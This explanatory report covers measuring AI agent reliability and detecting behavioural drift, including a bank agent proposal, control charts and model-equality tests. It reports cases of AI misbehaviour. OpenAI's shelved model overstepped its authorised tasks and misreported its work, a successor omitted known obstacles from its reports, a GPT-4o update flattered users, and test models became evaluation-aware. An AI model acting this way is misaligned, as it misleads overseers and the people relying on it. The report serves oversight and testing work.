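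Developers have begun to simulate deployment as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on the company's own use of Codex. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a certain behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, its rate would probably be below 1 in 18,000, but it could still occur five or six times a day in a service that handles 100,000 tasks daily. OpenAI also cautions that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show.

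### Setting minimums for a bank's agent

A September 2026 draft by Hsu and colleagues shows how a bank could turn these ideas into conditions for approval. The bank states the level of autonomy, kind of work, permitted and prohibited actions, and controls for which it claims an agent is reliable. Before any run, it sets the minimum results, which the draft calls floors. The bank then reports success, consistency, robustness and rule-following separately.

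Even a score for safety alone can hide whether an agent commits serious breaches, which a bank needs to know. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a broken rule by the average severity of the breaches, then subtract the result from 1. A minor breach counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor breach on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious breach on 1%. A bank that allows no serious breaches would reject the second agent.

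One of the draft's examples is an agent that investigates alerts about suspicious transactions. It is allowed to read case files, draft a report and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve before the bank acts. The floors include never trying to contact a customer, close a case or make a regulatory filing, and never inventing facts in a report. The agent must also recognise more than a set share of the cases that fall outside its assigned work. The claim lasts for one month, or until the bank makes a material change to the model, the tools, the controls or the types of crime covered.

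The draft doesn't specify how many times a bank should repeat a test, and the floors mean little without that number. If 300 independent test reports contain no invented facts, the true share of reports with invented facts could still be 1%. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 alerts a month would send its analysts about 100 such reports a month. If 2,995 test reports contain no invented facts, the monthly number could still be 10.

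Readers of the claim also need to know who ran the tests. At the lowest of the draft's three levels of assurance, the bank only describes the agent from its own documents and settings. At the second, the bank tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. The overall level is the lowest level reached by any of the claim's four parts, so strong evidence about the agent's controls can't make up for weak evidence about its autonomy. The scheme is still a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues leave open which of their measures best predict real incidents.

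### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it also misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

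The model had improved in other ways. According to Mint, it was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Averaging scores for persistence and staying within scope could have hidden the problem, because a gain in the first would have offset a loss in the second. In its decision, OpenAI treated scope more like one of the floors in the banking proposal.

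Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, which makes good test results harder to trust.

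Those comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved GPT-6.1. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 did worse than Astra on one measure of it. Jain's reported remarks describe the standard but give no failure rate or number of runs, so outsiders can't use them to check whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard.

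## Tracking behaviour after deployment

Under the banking proposal, a reliability claim lapses when the bank makes a material change to the model or the tools. But the bank may not know about a change, because the supplier can alter the model, or the software that runs it, without renaming the product. *Drift* is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves on the same inputs. Unlike the drift of character within one long conversation, it persists when the user starts a new conversation.

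### What can change under the same name

An airline that buys its agent's model from a supplier can see only some of the possible changes.

| What changes | Example | What the airline can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier points the name "latest" at a newer model | Nothing, unless the supplier announces it or the airline requests a dated version |
| Instructions | The supplier adds a length limit to its app's hidden instructions | Its own instructions, but usually not the supplier's |
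| Settings | The supplier lowers the default amount of reasoning | The settings it chooses itself |
| Serving software | The supplier compresses the model or moves it to other chips | Usually nothing |
| Tools | A booking system renames a field | Changes to its own tools |
| Users | Holidaymakers replace business travellers | The requests themselves |
| The world | A strike cancels hundreds of flights | The event, but not always its effect on the agent |

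Suppliers can have ordinary reasons for unannounced changes, such as saving money, coping with busy periods and blocking newly discovered attacks (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the paper that gives these reasons, also describes three incidents in 2025 in which people using the chatbot Grok on the social network X got a version with altered instructions. At the time, two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update.

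Some suppliers attach a system fingerprint to each reply, a code that identifies the configuration that produced it. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) uses these codes to check companies that resell access to models. If the code changes during a 25-turn conversation, the reseller may have switched models.

New customers and new fare rules can lower the agent's success rate as much as drift can, although they are not drift in the strict sense because they change the inputs.

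### Changes that developers missed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of early users had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It believes the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreement.

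Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in its serving software. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change on 29 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

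The best-documented case of 2026 also involves Claude Code. On 14 April Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported complaints about Claude's performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which followed nine days later, traces such complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
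| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a fault deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn | Claude became forgetful and repeated itself |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the length of Claude's messages | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

None of these changes affected customers who reached the models through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. An agent's behaviour can therefore change when its scaffold changes, even if the company keeps the same model version. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Any test that starts each run in a new session would have missed the second fault.

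Outside researchers can detect a change but rarely find its cause. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT responds to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. It compares ChatGPT-5's responses through the API in October 2025 with an earlier benchmark run from August, which used the same model name and 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as disagreeing. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Differences between the two test runs could explain part of this, but ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, which makes a change to ChatGPT-5 more likely.

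ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ordinary ChatGPT app, even though OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating the app's behaviour. An airline should therefore test its agent through the interface its customers use.

### Setting up regular checks

1. Freeze a *probe set*, a fixed set of test tasks to rerun at intervals. Hold the same conditions fixed as for repeated runs of a single task. Include some long sessions and some with a pause of more than an hour.
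2. Keep part of the set secret from the staff who write the agent's instructions, so that they can't tailor the instructions to it. The supplier receives every task that the airline runs, so hold a few back for major updates.
3. Pin the version by requesting a dated model instead of the latest one, and keep the scaffold's version fixed too. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so run the old and new ones side by side before switching.
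4. Rerun the probe set every week and after every known change, with the settings that customers get.
5. Grade a random sample of real requests each week. Complaints help to locate faults, but they don't show how common the faults are.
6. Investigate before blaming the model. Check the tools, the database and the instructions, then regrade some saved runs from an earlier month. If their marks have changed, the grader has drifted.

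Comparing the probe set with real requests helps to narrow down the cause:

| Probe set | Real requests | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model, its instructions, its settings or the serving software |
| Unchanged | Worse | New kinds of request, live tools, new fare rules, or a fault that the probes don't trigger |
| Worse | Unchanged | The grader, an outdated answer key, or a fault in requests that are rare in practice |

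*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends two further checks. One is a null test, which measures the noise floor by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The other is to state how large a change the drift test could have missed. For example, if an agent succeeds on 90% of 400 independent runs in each of two weeks, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about ±4 percentage points, so the result is too imprecise to conclude that nothing changed.

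Kaplan deliberately caused drift by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to carry out harmful requests. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, some of the separate scores changed while the overall score stayed the same. An airline monitoring an AI system should therefore track payments, honesty and refusals separately.

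One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An airline that might reduce its agent's reasoning to save money should run the probe set at both settings. The evidence comes from two small models deliberately trained on harmful advice, so it doesn't show how often a supplier's updates cause this kind of hidden drift.

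### How small a fall the checks can detect

A *control chart* plots the success rate each week and marks limits that an unchanged agent would rarely cross. If an agent usually succeeds 90% of the time and the airline grades n independent runs a week, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

If an agent normally succeeds in 90% of runs, its weekly success rate over 400 runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Control limits usually lie three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the normal rate, here at 85.5% and 94.5%. An unchanged agent would cross one of them in roughly 1 week in 400.

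If the agent's true success rate drops to 80%, next week's result will almost certainly fall below the lower limit. If it drops to 87%, the chance is about 17% each week, so the airline would wait six weeks on average for an alarm.

The airline can also compare two longer periods. The number of runs it needs in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770 runs in each period, so each period must last more than four weeks at 400 runs a week.

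Rare faults are much harder to detect this way. Anthropic's routing fault at one point affected 0.8% of requests. If all of those requests had failed, a 90% success rate would have fallen only to about 89.3%, and detecting that drop would take about 28,000 runs in each period. Checking for a specific symptom can work far better, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters in answers.

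A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, detects small but lasting falls sooner by adding up shortfalls over time. To look for a fall from 90% to 87%, the airline subtracts each week's success rate from the midpoint, 88.5%, and adds the difference to a running total. If the total would become negative, the airline resets it to zero. It investigates if the total exceeds 4 percentage points.

| Week | Success rate | 88.5 minus the rate | Running total |
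|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 86.5% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 87.0% | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The total exceeds 4 in week 5, although no week came close enough to 85.5% to cause concern on the ordinary chart. With these settings, the CUSUM takes three to four weeks on average to detect a fall to 87%, compared with six for the ordinary chart, and false alarms are about as rare. An *exponentially weighted moving average* works similarly. It might give the latest week 20% of the weight and the previous average 80%, so several poor weeks in a row pull the average down.

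These calculations assume a fresh sample of tasks each week, as with real requests. With a fixed probe set, the success rate varies less because the hard tasks are the same every week. If D is the share of pairs of runs of the same task that end differently, the standard deviation of the success rate over n runs is √(D / 2n). With 400 runs and a D of 9%, it is about 1.1 points, which narrows the limits to 86.8% and 93.2%. Detecting a fall to 87% would then take about half as many runs. Repeating old tasks adds little evidence about how well the agent does a whole job, but it is an efficient way to find out whether the agent has changed on those tasks.

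A server fault can affect many of a week's runs at once, which makes the weekly rate vary more than either formula predicts. The airline should therefore compare its limits with the actual variation over several weeks with no known changes.

### Comparing outputs instead of success rates

An update can change what an agent writes without changing its success rate enough to notice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for such changes by comparing the outputs of two versions directly.

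The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from both versions and measures D, which here is the share of positions at which two answers have different tokens. If D is higher for answers from different versions than for answers from the same version, the model may have changed. The same comparison was used earlier to separate the effect of a new wording from noise. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester repeatedly mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the gap. If only 1% of the random splits give a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

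*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test rarely detected when a compressed version of a small model replaced the original. Its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is little better than chance if the threshold for false alarms is 5%. Copies of the same model could also look quite different when running on different serving software, so a positive result doesn't prove that the supplier replaced the model.

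An airline that uses an open model can run its own trusted copy for comparison. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer to each prompt from the supplier and typically 100 from the trusted copy. The test then ranks the supplier's answer among the others by its probability under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from top to bottom across prompts.

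Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method for suppliers that release log probabilities, the logarithms of a model's probabilities for its next token. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The values vary slightly between identical requests because of server load, so the tester averages ten requests from each period and applies the same shuffling test. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Testing a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

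The researchers used this method to monitor 189 model services from ten suppliers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large reseller, provided log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also examines only the first token of a reply, but its method doesn't require special access.

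None of these methods shows whether the agent still pays the right refunds. An airline could run the cheapest method every hour and rerun its probe set whenever that method detects a change.

### Two comparisons that need care

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which many users thought was getting worse. The June version was better at the paper's programming problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. It added formatting marks around its code, so the share of programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of its programs were correct, compared with 52% for the March version. A company that fed the answers straight into other software would still have found that its product had stopped working.

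GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones also fell, from 84% to 51%. The first version of the study had tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor, two members of the Princeton group, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this distorted the result. When they tested composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability.

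The 84% comes from the revised study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%. The two groups' results probably differ because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included even numbers and multiples of 5, which are easy to recognise. The March version may have identified the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

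Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers varied when they ran the same version twice. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but only 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so randomness alone can't explain the change. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points while 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

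A more recent comparison, *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), has a different problem. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals, giving it each prompt ten times in 2024 and again in 2025.

| | 2024 (GPT-3.5) | 2025 (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| All ten answers right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
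| All ten answers wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| All ten answers the same | 80.2% | 86.8% |

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025, so the results show that GPT-5 mini did somewhat better, not that one model became more consistent over time. To separate the two effects, they would have had to run GPT-3.5 again in 2025. Any difference from its 2024 results would have been drift, and the gap between the two models in 2025 would have shown the effect of the new model.

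Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D* presents the 73% as a measure of consistency. But that figure excludes the hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times, which it answered just as consistently. ChatGPT also strongly tended to answer "true", and in 2025 it correctly judged only 16.4% of the hypotheses that research had not supported. This and its average accuracy imply that such hypotheses made up at most about 24% of the set. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been right at least about 76% of the time and perfectly consistent.

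### What EU law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets special requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout its lifecycle. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must monitor how it works, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. If the provider makes a substantial change that it did not plan for in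 the original assessment, the system may need to be reassessed.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as lifts.

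The Act does not specify how consistent a system must be or how many runs are needed to show it. A provider that reruns 50 tasks once a year and one that grades 400 runs a week could both claim to monitor performance, but only the second would have much chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 87%.
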